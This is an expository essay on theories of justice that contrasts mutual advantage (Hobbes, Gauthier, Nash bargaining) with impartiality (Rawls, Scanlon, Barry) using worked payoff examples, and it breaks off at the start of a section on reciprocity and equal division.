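Rawls had a good reason not to let the parties bargain with full knowledge, as Gauthier does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Locke, whose contractors know their sex and wealth. Starting from equal political right, they could still rationally agree to a constitution under which only men with enough property may vote. Rawls's remedy was to take away this knowledge. Barry agreed that bargaining with full knowledge could produce unjust terms, but he proposed changing the parties' motive instead. Someone who wants terms that others can accept will not use his wealth to extract better ones, so there is less need to hide it from him. By 1995 Barry opposed both parts of Rawls's combination. According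 to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), *Justice as Impartiality* restates his case against mutual advantage and against using a veil to find out what impartiality requires.

Harsanyi and Rawls are in the same cell, but their veils differ. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person he is. Rawls's parties don't know anyone's desires or circumstances. According to the Encyclopedia, one reason for withholding this information is that people may have formed their desires under unjust conditions. In a segregated society, for example, a chooser who gave equal weight to everyone's existing preferences would have to count racist ones. Rawls's thicker veil also makes it harder for a party to work out an average, though it does not obviously give him a reason to use maximin instead.

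No writer in the table fits the last cell, but choosers could both want fair terms and not know who they are. Rawls briefly considered parties with moral beliefs, and Barry devoted a section of *Theories of Justice* to original positions without self-interest.

A theory can coherently place self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance, and Harsanyi's does so without mixing two ideas of justice. For his charge to succeed, Barry therefore has to show that the parts Rawls borrowed from mutual advantage conflict with the parts that belong to impartiality. Two replies deny that they do.

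### Bovens on two kinds of disinterest

Luc Bovens (1994), in *Rawls on Mutual Disinterest and Hume's Subjective Circumstances of Justice*, discusses one of the places where the two theories seem to conflict, though he does not mention Barry. Rawls says that the parties are not egoists, but he also treats mutual disinterest as his version of Hume's remark that justice arises from "the selfishness and confin'd generosity of men". Bovens thinks these statements contradict each other as they stand, and that Rawls used "mutual disinterest" for two different things.

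In one sense, mutual disinterest is a motive. When a party imagines being some particular person, it cares about that person's interests, whatever they are, and about nobody else's. Bovens argues that people already reason like this when they ask whether they would object to an action if they might be anyone it affects. They have to ask what would be good for each person involved, rather than rely on their own tastes or simply adopt the victim's aims. Someone who loves attention might not mind being the victim of a notorious crime, and a victim may have learned to put the wrongdoer's interests before her own.

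In the other sense, mutual disinterest is information the parties use when they choose principles, namely that real people are moderately selfish. Bovens compares the parties to players who settle the rules of a card game before anyone deals. The players need to know how many decks they will have and whether everyone will be playing to win, but it makes no difference whether they feel competitive while they discuss the rules.

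This answers part of Barry's charge. If the circumstances of justice describe the world the principles are for, Rawls can accept Hume's description without accepting a Hobbesian theory, because an impartial judge also needs to know that people are somewhat selfish and that there is not enough of everything to go round. Bovens also rebuts the complaint that nobody should care what a group of egoists would choose, by pointing out that the parties are not egoists.

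He does not show that the parties would choose the difference principle. A party who cares about the interests of whoever it turns out to be could still choose the highest average, as Harsanyi thought it should. Rough equality of power is also harder to explain as mere information than selfishness or scarcity is. Suppose the parties learned that one group in their society could easily dominate another. On an impartial view, they would have even more reason to want principles of justice, but for Hume, questions of justice would not arise between such groups. Rawls seems to side with Hume by including rough equality among the circumstances of justice, and the distinction between motives and information does not explain why he should.

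### Freeman on the parties and the citizens

The philosopher Samuel Freeman replied to critics of Rawls in a 2006 review. According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Freeman argued that the parties in the original position have a different motive from the citizens who use it to think about justice. He also argued that Rawls always meant benefit compared with a fair baseline when he spoke of mutual advantage.

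In terms of the table, Rawls's parties belong with Harsanyi's chooser, but his citizens, who know who they are and have a sense of justice, are closer to Scanlon's choosers. Suppose the principles require a rich woman to pay a tax that she could evade. Her representative behind the veil agreed to the tax because she might have turned out to be poor. She pays it because she thinks it is fair. Barry required a theory's motive to give people a steady reason to keep its rules, and the sense of justice does this for Rawls's principles. If Barry meant that Rawls relies on self-interest to make people behave impartially, Freeman's distinction refutes him.

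The distinction is less helpful in defending the choice of principles. A citizen who already wants terms that others can accept could ask directly what they would have reason to reject, so she might wonder why she should consult disinterested parties at all. Rawls's answer was that disinterest keeps the problem clear and definite. This works only if the parties' choice is definite, and Barry and Harsanyi both argued that self-interested parties would choose some version of average well-being over the difference principle. The point about baselines answers the objection that Rawls lets the strong exploit their strength, but it also confirms that the difference principle does not depend on gains over no agreement.

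Lister thinks that Freeman's reply does not resolve the underlying objection, because the citizens' motive is not purely impartial either. He quotes Rawls's remark that "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others". The rich woman will pay her tax if she can expect other people to pay theirs. She resembles Hobbes's egoists, who keep the peace only if others do, but unlike them she goes on paying when she could cheat undetected. In 1991 Allan Gibbard argued that this mixture is a motive in its own right, and that it fits neither of Barry's two kinds of theory.

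## The case for justice as mutual advantage

Someone with no sense of justice needs some other reason to pay a tax she could evade. Defenders of justice as mutual advantage look for that reason among the aims she already has. They do not assume that people are moral equals, or that anyone owes anyone anything before there is an agreement.

### Glaucon, Hobbes and the Foole

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon explains why people would make a pact to treat one another justly. On this account, the best thing for a person is to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Most people are too weak to count on the best outcome, so they give up wronging one another in exchange for protection. Glaucon does not believe this and wants Socrates to refute it. He makes the task harder with the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible,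 then seduces the queen and seizes the throne. The owner of such a ring would have no reason to keep the pact.

Hobbes faced the same difficulty. In *Leviathan* he argues with a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) presents the dispute as a game between two people, Claudia and Laura. Suppose they are farmers, and Claudia is to help with Laura's harvest this week in return for help with her own next week. Each values an exchange of help at 2 and no help at 1. Getting help without returning it is worth 3, and giving help without getting any back is worth 0. Once Claudia has helped her, Laura does better by not helping in return. Claudia foresees this and refuses to help, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

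Hobbes replied that people who break their promises get a reputation for it, and others stop dealing with them. On these figures, Laura gains 1 by cheating Claudia and loses 1 each time a neighbour refuses to exchange help with her, so cheating is a mistake if she expects more than one further exchange. This answer makes no appeal to fairness, but it requires the neighbours to find out what she did and shun her for it. By this reasoning, she should still cheat if she has the shepherd's ring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that people in a large community may not be able to tell who has cheated.

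Defenders of the view think its main strength is that it needs no moral premise. An argument from the equal worth of persons is unlikely to persuade someone who does not care about equal worth, and James Buchanan, an economist in Hobbes's tradition, asked why anyone should care about it. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, describes but rejects the thought behind this question, that a person has a reason to do something only if it satisfies one of her desires or serves her interests. If that is right, anyone who asks the powerful to restrain themselves has to explain how the powerful would benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's explanation that other people can hurt us and that we can all gain by working together.

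### Dividing the gains

People who all have a reason to agree must still choose which agreement to make. If A gets 50 on his own and B gets 10, both would gain from either X (90 for A, 25 for B) or Y (72 for A, 40 for B). A would refuse Z, which would give him only 45.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. For each arrangement, it multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement, and it selects the arrangement with the largest product.

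| | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| Y | 22 | 30 | 660 |

If we set aside lotteries between arrangements, which Nash allowed, the rule selects Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four plausible conditions that only Nash's rule satisfies together. The case for the rule rests on these conditions, not on any moral importance of the product. One condition is that the parties leave no gains unclaimed, and another is that the result does not depend on the units used to measure the payoffs. Counting A's income in pence instead of pounds multiplies both products by 100 and leaves Y ahead. For the same reason, applying the rule never requires asking whether B needs the money more than A does.

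In *Morals by Agreement*, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier used a different rule, called minimax relative concession. Each party claims the most it could get from any arrangement the other would accept, then measures what it concedes as a fraction of the gain it claimed. A's best arrangement is X, with a gain of 40, and B's is Y, with a gain of 30. X requires B to give up 15 of his 30, or 50 per cent, while Y requires A to give up 18 of his 40, or 45 per cent. Gauthier's rule selects the arrangement whose largest concession is smallest, which is again Y.

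The two rules always agree when there are only two acceptable arrangements and each party prefers a different one, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose A and B could also choose U, which gives A 82 and B 30. The product of their gains is 32 times 20, or 640, so Nash's rule still selects Y. Gauthier's rule selects U, because A concedes a fifth of his claim there and B concedes a third.

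Both rules take the baseline as given. Suppose A could wreck B's crops if they failed to agree, leaving B with nothing and A with 2 less. A and B now gain 42 and 25 under X, and 24 and 40 under Y. The products are 1,050 and 960, so Nash's rule selects X. Gauthier's rule does too. A gets 18 more than before because he is able to hurt B.

Gauthier blocks this with the Lockean proviso, a separate limit on the baseline that he adapted from Locke. It forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that A makes B's position worse if B ends up with less than he could expect in A's absence. B would have 10 if A did not exist, so A may not bargain by threatening to reduce him to 0. But A may live on 50 and leave B at 10, because Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. The proviso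 determines what each party may bring to the bargain, and the rule of relative concession then divides what they gain by cooperating.

A self-interested A has no obvious reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier argued that A needs B to keep the agreement, and that B will not keep terms he accepted under duress once the duress ends. That is a good reason for A to be careful, but not to accept the proviso, since A might be able to keep up the threat for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty in general terms. If theorists limit the baseline on moral grounds, it is unclear what the agreement adds, and if they set no limits, the outcome may depend only on who can threaten whom.

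The proviso also explains why Gauthier objected that Rawls's principles do not respect the bargain. Rawls describes society as a venture for mutual advantage, but applying the difference principle means comparing people's shares only with each other and ignoring what each person could have had alone and what each contributes. A might have to accept Z, although he has taken nothing from B.

In a passage Otsuka quotes, Rawls answers that threat advantage cannot be the basis of political justice, and he lists native endowments alongside wealth and political power. Gauthier would not call A's talent a threat, since B would be no better off if A had never been born. Rawls sees A's refusal to work for B's benefit as exploiting a lucky advantage, while Gauthier sees it as declining to help. Bargaining calculations cannot settle that disagreement, because they require the parties to have a baseline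 already.

### The noisy neighbours

Barry opened *Theories of Justice* with "the case of the noxious neighbors", taken from Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), a lecture about Matthew the trumpeter and Luke the pianist. According to the British Academy memoir of Barry, most people thought the lecture had more to do with game theory than with moral philosophy, but Barry placed it in one of the main traditions of thinking about justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how much each man values each kind of evening, from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

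| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If Luke and Matthew fail to agree, both play, which is worse for each of them than any way of taking turns. Even if Luke played every evening, Matthew would get 2/9 instead of 1/9. Every way of taking turns therefore meets the requirement that everyone gain, and the choice among them depends entirely on the bargaining rule. On these figures, Nash's rule gives Luke one evening in fourteen and Gauthier's gives him four in eleven. Braithwaite's gave him slightly more, 17 in 43, but all three rules give Matthew more evenings than Luke.

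In his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Suppes (1958) admired the attempt to apply mathematics to a moral problem but doubted that the intricate geometry behind the solution would sway the two bachelors. Luke could object more simply that he gets fewer evenings because the din bothers him more. If he hardened himself to it, so that an evening of both instruments was worth 1/8 to him instead of 0, Nash's rule would raise his share from about 7 per cent to about 20 per cent, even though neither man would value an evening of playing alone any differently.

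Matthew does not need to threaten Luke, since both men know what will happen if they do not agree. Gauthier's proviso may not help Luke either. The trumpet leaves him worse off than an empty flat next door would, but the proviso allows people to worsen others' situations to avoid worsening their own, as Matthew would if he gave up playing.

Barry concluded that an agreement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Il Sole 24 Ore's *mind the Economy/ Justice 127* draws the same lesson from delivery riders who accept badly paid work because they would otherwise earn nothing. A consistent defender of mutual advantage cannot award Luke half the evenings out of sympathy. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Barry explains that if the terms do not reflect bargaining power, those who could have got more have an incentive to upset them. Making the terms reflect bargaining power is therefore supposed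 to help the agreement last, but it is also what makes the agreement unfair.

### When cheating pays

Barry also argued that self-interested people would not keep the agreement even if its terms did match their power. As Cross reports, he thought that self-interest works against an agreement once people have made it. Laura wants a rule of mutual help because it serves her, but she would do even better if everyone else followed it and she stayed at home. Barry therefore held that the theory was inconsistent, since rules are judged by what everyone gains from following them, but each person is motivated by what she gains from her own next act.

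Gauthier had tried to deal with this problem in 1986 by distinguishing between straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever is best for themselves at the time, and constrained maximisers, who do their part in a fair arrangement if they gain from it and expect others to do theirs. A constrained maximiser will help with Claudia's harvest even if she could stay at home without anyone finding out, but she looks after herself when she meets a known cheat. If people can tell the two types apart, constrained maximisers get 2 from their dealings with one another and a cheat never gets more than 1. So anyone who could choose which type to be would have a selfish reason to be a constrained maximiser.

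People cannot always tell who is constrained. Suppose half the farmers are constrained, and they always recognise one another but sometimes mistake a cheat for one of themselves. With the harvest figures, being constrained pays only if they make that mistake less than a third of the time. If nine farmers in ten are constrained, it pays at error rates of up to 47 per cent. Gauthier's argument is therefore stronger in a society that is already fairly honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that critics have questioned whether people can bind themselves to a disposition that will sometimes require them to act against their interests. It calls the approach less influential than appeals to guilt or reputation.

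Gauthier answered Barry in a chapter of Kelly's *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998). According to Cross, Gauthier argued that people do best in the long run if others see them as trustworthy, and that the best way to be seen as trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff, in the same volume, added that some cheating does not matter unless it spreads and accumulates, and whether it does is a question of fact. Cross thinks the facts could go either way and finds it strange that whether something is justice should depend on them.

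The reply is convincing for neighbours who deal with each other every year and cannot easily hide their characters, but less so for a factory owner who can dump waste in a river at night. Where the reply succeeds, people no longer act for their own advantage. A trustworthy taxpayer does not work out whether honesty will benefit her this time, although she may once have had a selfish reason to become honest. Gauthier then escapes Barry's charge by giving her something close to the sense of justice that Rawls attributes to citizens, except that hers covers only arrangements from which she gains.

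Gauthier later moved further from the idea that rational people maximise their own utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2013 he stopped treating the problem as a bargain and described the parties as rational cooperators, who do not want to waste any of the possible benefits of cooperation. They choose the arrangement in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. For A and B this is equivalent to the old rule, since someone who concedes 45 per cent of his possible gain keeps 55 per cent. The important change was in the idea of rationality, and the Foole has no obvious reason to accept the new one.

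### What justice is and why anyone should be just

Nielsen does not see mutual advantage as a rival to impartiality, because he separates what justice is from what motivates people to be just. He borrows Kant's distinction between a morally good man, who is committed to morality, and a man of good morals, who may do the same things out of self-interest. For the morally good man, asking why he should be just is like asking why he ought to do what he ought to do, but an amoralist can sensibly ask the question, and a Hobbesian can often answer it.

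The answer does not cover every case. A starving family may gain by sending its children to work in harsh conditions, and a desperate man may gain by selling himself into slavery. The employer and the buyer gain too. A Hobbesian might reply that such bargains never benefit the strong for long, because the weak will not keep them, but Nielsen calls this "a rather chancy empirical claim". A ruling class that is secure enough may have no selfish reason to treat the poor justly, and people who can neither contribute nor retaliate have even less to bargain with.

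Gauthier would not accept the role that Nielsen gives him. He suspected that traditional morality was a "ragbag of views" with no single rationale, and he wanted to keep only the part that each person has reason to accept. If someone objects that the slave's contract is unjust in the ordinary sense, he can reply that he is proposing to revise that sense. Nielsen admits that an appeal to everyday morality begs the question against such a person. Nielsen's distinction helps readers who already think the contract unjust see what they can still learn from Hobbes, but it gives a convinced Hobbesian no reason to stop calling his theory a theory of justice.

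### Justice as convention

Peter Vanderschraaf, a current defender of mutual advantage, treats justice as a system of conventions in *Strategic Justice* (2019). Driving on the left is a convention in Britain because each driver has a reason to keep left as long as the others do. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. If the rules of justice are equilibria, Barry's objection about motives is much weaker, because nobody can gain by breaking those rules alone. Laura's promise can be part of an equilibrium if her neighbours will refuse to help a cheat.

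Game theorists have also tried to show how fair conventions could arise among people who have no concern for fairness. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled a population whose members meet in pairs to divide a good. Each member always claims a third, a half or two thirds of it, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Strategies that do well become more common. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeated his experiment from 200 random starting points, most populations ended up with everyone claiming half. When it made people somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same claim, all the populations did. But the claimants in this model differ only in what they claim, so neither side has a stronger fallback, unlike in the case of Luke and Matthew.

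There are also too many equilibria. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of cooperation, found that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who deviate. That includes norms nobody would want to call just, such as those that lead families to kill their daughters for honour. Vanderschraaf therefore needs a way to choose among stable rules, and he looks for conventions that would survive renegotiation as technology, resources and population change.

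According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's rule has a property of this kind, but it can also leave a party with less when there is more to share. Michael Moehler, another recent writer in this tradition, adds a guaranteed minimum to Nash's rule. A minimum of 45 would rule out both X and Y and leave only Z, which A has no selfish reason to accept. A minimum of 30 would allow Y, but someone would have to explain to A why B's needs should limit the bargain at all.

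## The case for justice as impartiality

Defenders of justice as impartiality suppose that A and B both want to find rules that neither could reasonably reject. On this view, A already wants terms that B could accept, so he would not ask why B's needs should limit the bargain.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon (1982), in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, used this idea to explain what it is for an act to be wrong. An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of general rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement".

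"Informed" excludes agreements that depend on superstition or on false beliefs about what an act will lead to, even if people had good grounds for those beliefs. "Unforced" excludes coercion and the pressure on people in a weak bargaining position, whose opponents can hold out longer. A therefore cannot defend X by pointing out that he has 50 to live on if the talks fail and B has only 10. Similarly, Matthew cannot claim extra evenings on the grounds that Luke suffers more when they both play.

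Whether people can reasonably reject a rule depends on their aim, which is to find rules for everyone. Given this aim, it would be unreasonable for someone to reject a rule because it burdens him if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept severe and avoidable hardship for the sake of others. But it would also be reasonable to refuse, and that is enough to put a rule imposing such hardship in doubt.

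Scanlon assumes that everyone in the imagined agreement equally wants to find such rules, but he does not assume this about people in the real world. The rules still apply to a thief who has no interest in justifying himself, as long as he could not reasonably reject them if he did want to justify himself.

Scanlon describes his choosers as mutually disinterested people who know their own situations and also have this desire. He denies that the desire is a form of benevolence. A benevolent B would have to decide how much weight to give A's income, whereas Scanlon's B can press his own claim and drop it if A's is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out that a person can withdraw an objection after learning that someone else has a stronger one, but cannot withdraw a pain because someone else's is worse.

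Scanlon thinks it can still help to imagine not knowing one's position, since people tend to take their own advantage too seriously. But he thinks Harsanyi and Rawls then asked a different question, namely what would best serve a single self-interested person who did not know his position. An arrangement can have the highest average because many people do slightly better under it while a few do much worse. A self-interested person who did not know his position might accept that risk, but the few who do badly may still have a reasonable objection.

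### The desire to justify oneself

In Scanlon's view, people who believe that an act is wrong refrain from it because they want to be able to justify their actions to others. He gives the example of being convinced by Peter Singer's article on famine. He thinks about how much good he could do for people in drought-stricken countries, and he also has what seems to him a distinct thought, that it would be wrong not to help them when it would cost him so little. Sympathy accounts for the first thought, but Scanlon argues that it does not account for the second.

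Wanting to justify oneself is different from wanting people to agree. A manager who promotes the best candidate can be satisfied with her reasons even if a disappointed colleague never accepts them. A landlord who uses arguments he knows are spurious to talk a confused tenant into a bad lease has the tenant's agreement but has not justified himself.

A Hobbesian factory owner wants to justify himself only when it is useful, so he has no reason to keep waste out of the river if nobody will find out. Scanlon's motive, the desire to be able to justify one's actions to others, would give him a reason, because he could not justify the dumping to the people who drink the water. The motive therefore fits the criterion of justice closely, as Barry required.

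Scanlon accepts that morality protects people's interests, and that anyone deciding which principles to reject will think about protection. He says that if people had no desire to justify themselves, they might have reason to instil it in one another by mass hypnosis. This is close to Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximiser. But Scanlon thinks people already have the desire, so protection is not their main reason for caring about morality.

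### Barry's version

Barry adopted Scanlon's test in *Theories of Justice*. He only briefly defended the motive behind it, the desire for agreed grounds. According to the London Review of Books, he called this desire "an original impulse of human nature" that develops under the normal conditions of life. He also applied the test more narrowly than Scanlon did. John Horton (1996) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* that Barry offers only a theory of justice, while Scanlon offers a theory of morality.

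*Justice as Impartiality* develops the test into a political theory. Cross finds three premises in it: human beings are morally equal, inequalities must be justifiable to those who get least, and nobody can justify a policy to those who do badly under it simply by saying that others do well. A majority would vote for a tax system that benefits 95 per cent of the population at the expense of the other 5 per cent, but the 5 per cent may be able to reject it reasonably. Barry wanted the choosers to know who they are because he thought people who did not know their own interests could not really agree to anything.

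Barry also argues from scepticism that nobody can be certain enough of any view of the good life to justify imposing it on others. Suppose a Catholic majority wants a law that makes everyone attend Mass. Its members think this would save souls, but their neighbours do not, and the majority cannot justify the law to them by appealing to Catholic belief. Barry thinks most people want to live in a society whose members freely accept its main rules. If so, the majority has a reason to accept religious freedom even though it remains convinced that its religion is true.

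Barry did not think justice settled every political question. He wanted constitutions to protect religious and sexual freedom, but he left taxes and the ownership of industry to ordinary politics because courts are badly suited to decide them. He still regarded the distribution of income as a matter of justice. He also thought justice requires a society to provide health care and education, but leaves open many questions about how to organise them.

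Citizens may vote on many other issues according to their own ideas of what is good. Barry imagines a referendum on a dam that would wipe out a rare fish, the snail darter. An environmentalist who loses the vote can think the dam a terrible mistake without thinking it unjust, as long as the procedure was fair. Barry holds that a fair procedure requires, beyond counting votes, that everyone have access to it and that people be willing to accept reasonable objections from anyone.

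### Comparing complaints

Scanlon gives no formula for deciding whose complaint is strongest. One could measure a complaint by how much the person loses compared with his best option, or by how badly off he is. A does best under X, with 90, and B does best under Z, with 45.

| | A's loss | B's loss | Largest loss | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Y | 18 | 5 | 18 | 40 |
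| Z | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

If the strength of a complaint depends on the size of the loss, A and B should choose Y, because the largest loss under Y is smaller than under X or Z. If it depends on how badly off the person is, they should choose Z, as the difference principle also requires. Neither measure favours X, although A would hold out for X in a bargain and Harsanyi's chooser would pick it. The test therefore gives some guidance even without a formula.

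Measuring by losses, however, makes the strength of B's complaint depend on which other options are available. If Z were not available, B's best option would be Y, and he would lose only 15 under X. A would still lose 18 under Y, so the measure would favour X. B's complaint about living on 25 should not weaken because a better option has disappeared. The measure also ignores that A still has 72 after losing 18. In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), the British philosopher Derek Parfit similarly objected that Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints goes wrong when people start from unequal levels of well-being.

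Scanlon himself considers both how much people would lose and how well off they are. A complaint is strong if the person's position is very bad and an alternative would make it much better. It weakens as his position improves, or as his possible gain shrinks relative to what others would have to give up. Moving from Y to Z would give B another 5 and cost A 27. If B can live decently on 40, it seems unreasonable for him to insist on Z. If he needs medicine that he can afford only with an income of 45, insisting on Z seems quite reasonable. Scanlon thinks we have to compare losses informally like this even to decide where the difference principle applies.

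Barry's premises seem to point more firmly to Z. Under Y, B gets less than an equal share, and Barry would not let A justify this merely by saying how well A does. But A could object that he would have had 50 without any agreement. They would then have to decide whether his 50 gives him a moral claim or only a stronger bargaining position. Scanlon says that others do not have to treat everything a person rationally wants as a legitimate interest, and that deciding which interests are legitimate takes moral argument. A and B therefore have to settle part of their dispute before they can apply the test.

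Several critics made this objection more generally. Cross reports Richard Arneson's complaint that the test amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules supported by the best moral reasons. Dowding writes in *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality* that many have criticised Scanlon and Barry for not defining "reasonable" precisely, and have suggested that its meaning varies between cultures. Rawls had expected a similar problem, and used a veil partly because he thought that people with full information could decide only a few obvious cases if they had to agree unanimously.

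Scanlon replied that he expected less from moral argument than Rawls did. He thought many sets of rules would probably pass the test, since there are various acceptable ways of making binding agreements or of assigning responsibility for people who need care. A society can settle on one set by convention, and breaking it is then wrong. Adams (2001) saw a difficulty with this. If two complete sets of principles are both reasonable, it seems that people could reasonably reject either one in order to adopt the other. Convention is a good answer where having a shared rule matters more than which rule it is, but a poor one for A and B, because whichever of them does worse under the convention can ask why it should favour the other.

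Barry replied that the choosers share a standard of reasonableness because his theory gives them one. Cross finds this unhelpful by itself, but adds that the choosers have also agreed not to insist on their own ideas of the good life, which makes agreement much easier. This argument is convincing for religious freedom, but A and B are arguing about income, and they could disagree just as sharply even if they shared every belief about how to live.

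Horton complained that he could not see how Barry got from the test to particular conclusions. He asked why it would be unreasonable to expect mountain climbers and deep-sea divers to pay part of the cost of treating their injuries, perhaps through insurance. A climber who said that nobody should go without treatment might not seem unreasonable, but neither might a taxpayer who said that he should not have to pay for other people's hobbies. Like Rawls's argument from maximin, the test is more decisive about basic liberties than about the distribution of money.

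### What the test assumes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, B has to object to X by saying what it does to him, for example that he cannot afford to heat his home. He cannot object simply that X is unjust, because people would then need to know which rules are unjust before they could use the test, and they would learn nothing new from it. He can call X unjust only after comparing his complaint with those that others would have about the alternatives.

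Andrew Williams, reviewing Barry's book in Times Higher Education, thought this answer led to another problem. If people may object to a rule only because of its effects on their own interests, they might have to accept one that permits a wrong but harms no particular person's interests. Allowing other kinds of personal complaint might avoid this. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a lawn will survive if nine people in ten keep off it, and the rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone from the majority can object that the rule fails to respect him, even if his preferred rule would keep everyone off the grass. His objection seems right, but he has to assume that race is a bad reason for giving people privileges, which already sounds like a judgment about justice.

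Parfit raised a related worry about the word "wrong". If it only means "forbidden by rules that nobody could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula is what Parfit called a "concealed tautology", which everyone could accept whatever their moral views. He thought Scanlon should instead claim that breaking such rules makes an act wrong in some further sense. That claim would be informative, though people could deny it.

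Scanlon admitted that he had not explained reasonable rejection in terms of anything more basic. He wanted to describe it clearly and show how other parts of morality depend on it. Barry similarly says, in a passage Horton quotes, that he is "not in the least embarrassed" to have brought in substantive moral ideas, since he never expected to get results from rationality alone.

This raises the question of why Barry needed an imaginary agreement. Weale called it an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle" and thought that such a device should produce something surprising. In *Contractual Justice: A Modest Defence* (1996), a reply to his critics, Barry asked whether the device was necessary and, if not, whether it was still useful. Cross thinks Barry always meant it as an aid to clear argument, and that one could reach the same conclusions without it. The device does at least make it harder to ignore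 B, because we have to ask what B could say against X.

Matt Matravers argued that Barry's theory can compete with mutual advantage only if people already accept that human beings are fundamentally equal. Barry agreed that he was showing what follows from this belief. His theory therefore has no answer to Buchanan's question of why anyone should care about equality. Barry also cannot object that Rawls started from moral assumptions, because he did the same. He can still object that a self-interested choice is a poor way to work out what equality requires.

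### Strangers and other loyalties

Barry hoped that the desire to justify oneself would support claims of justice beyond a person's own country. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who reviewed *Theories of Justice* for the London Review of Books in 1989, doubted that this desire was strong enough. Most people can imagine explaining themselves to a neighbour, but Barry asks them to put themselves in the position of anyone at all, including people in poor countries whom they will never meet. Hawthorn found it hard to see how such a wide concern could develop in anyone's actual life. He borrowed the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that a reason is unlikely to move people unless they can see it as a reason from where they now are.

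Scanlon thinks the motive is stronger than it looks. People often make considerable sacrifices to avoid admitting that they cannot justify their actions or institutions, and when they behave badly, he thinks self-interest and self-deception have diverted the motive. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, agrees that philosophers have underrated the appeal of his account. But Scanlon's explanation of bad behavior supports Hawthorn's doubt, because people can deceive themselves more easily about those who are far away. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt may tell herself that the workers who made it are glad of the job, because no worker is there to contradict her. Hawthorn's remedy was more political discussion, which might lead people to care about considerations that do not yet move them.

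Even people who have the desire for agreement may care more about something else. Horton thought this was a greater problem for Barry than for Scanlon. Scanlon meant his theory to cover all of morality, so no moral considerations outside it could compete with the desire for agreement. Barry's theory covers only justice, which leaves out much of what people value in religion, love and loyalty, so he has to explain why justice should take priority when it conflicts with them. Diemut Bubeck made a similar objection because she thought care for others could sometimes matter as much as justice.

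Barry replied that justice leaves people plenty of freedom. It does not require parents to treat other people's children like their own, or anyone to choose friends impartially, because the choosers could reasonably reject rules that left too little room for personal discretion. This answer works well for parents and friends, but less well for a believer who thinks saving souls matters more than reaching agreement with unbelievers. Barry can show him that others could reasonably reject a religious law, but he cannot show that their objection should matter more to him than their salvation.

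Barry thought it absurd to demand that a theory of justice "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave justly. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants an argument that would convert a tyrant. But Barry rejected mutual advantage partly because self-interested people would not reliably keep their agreements, so he needs a good number of people to care about justifying themselves to others. Some of these people may be willing to follow fair rules only as long as others do.

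## Reciprocity as a third position

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard thought Barry had left no room for people who are willing to follow fair rules as long as others do. In "Constructing Justice", a 1991 discussion of *Theories of Justice*, he argued that Rawls had this motive in mind.

### Gibbard's reply to Barry

As Lister reports it, Gibbard's middle position is that people pursue their own aims but are committed, on principle and not as a strategy, to treating well those who treat them well. Suppose Claudia has helped with Laura's harvest. Laura might help in return only because she will need Claudia again next year, which would be strategic. If she has Gibbard's motive, she helps because Claudia helped her, and would do so even if she were about to move away for good. But if Claudia had refused to help, Laura would feel free to refuse too.

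Gauthier's constrained maximiser would also help Claudia before leaving, but he became that sort of person for a selfish reason, while someone with Gibbard's motive needs no selfish reason to return fair treatment. Gauthier also measures the gains from a bargain against what each side would have had alone, whereas Rawls measures gains from a fair starting point.

It is harder to say how she differs from an impartial person. Rawls describes impartiality as a form of altruism, in which people are moved simply by the general good. Barry's choosers are not altruists in this sense, because they press their own claims and want terms that nobody could reasonably reject. A chooser might reasonably reject a rule that made him keep paying taxes after everyone else had stopped. Barry could therefore accept that some duties lapse when others do not comply, but he would have to show this by testing each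 rule for reasonable rejection. Gibbard instead includes the condition that others comply in the motive itself.

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage. In a note, he agreed with Gibbard, against Barry, that his own theory belonged with reciprocity.

### Equal division as the baseline

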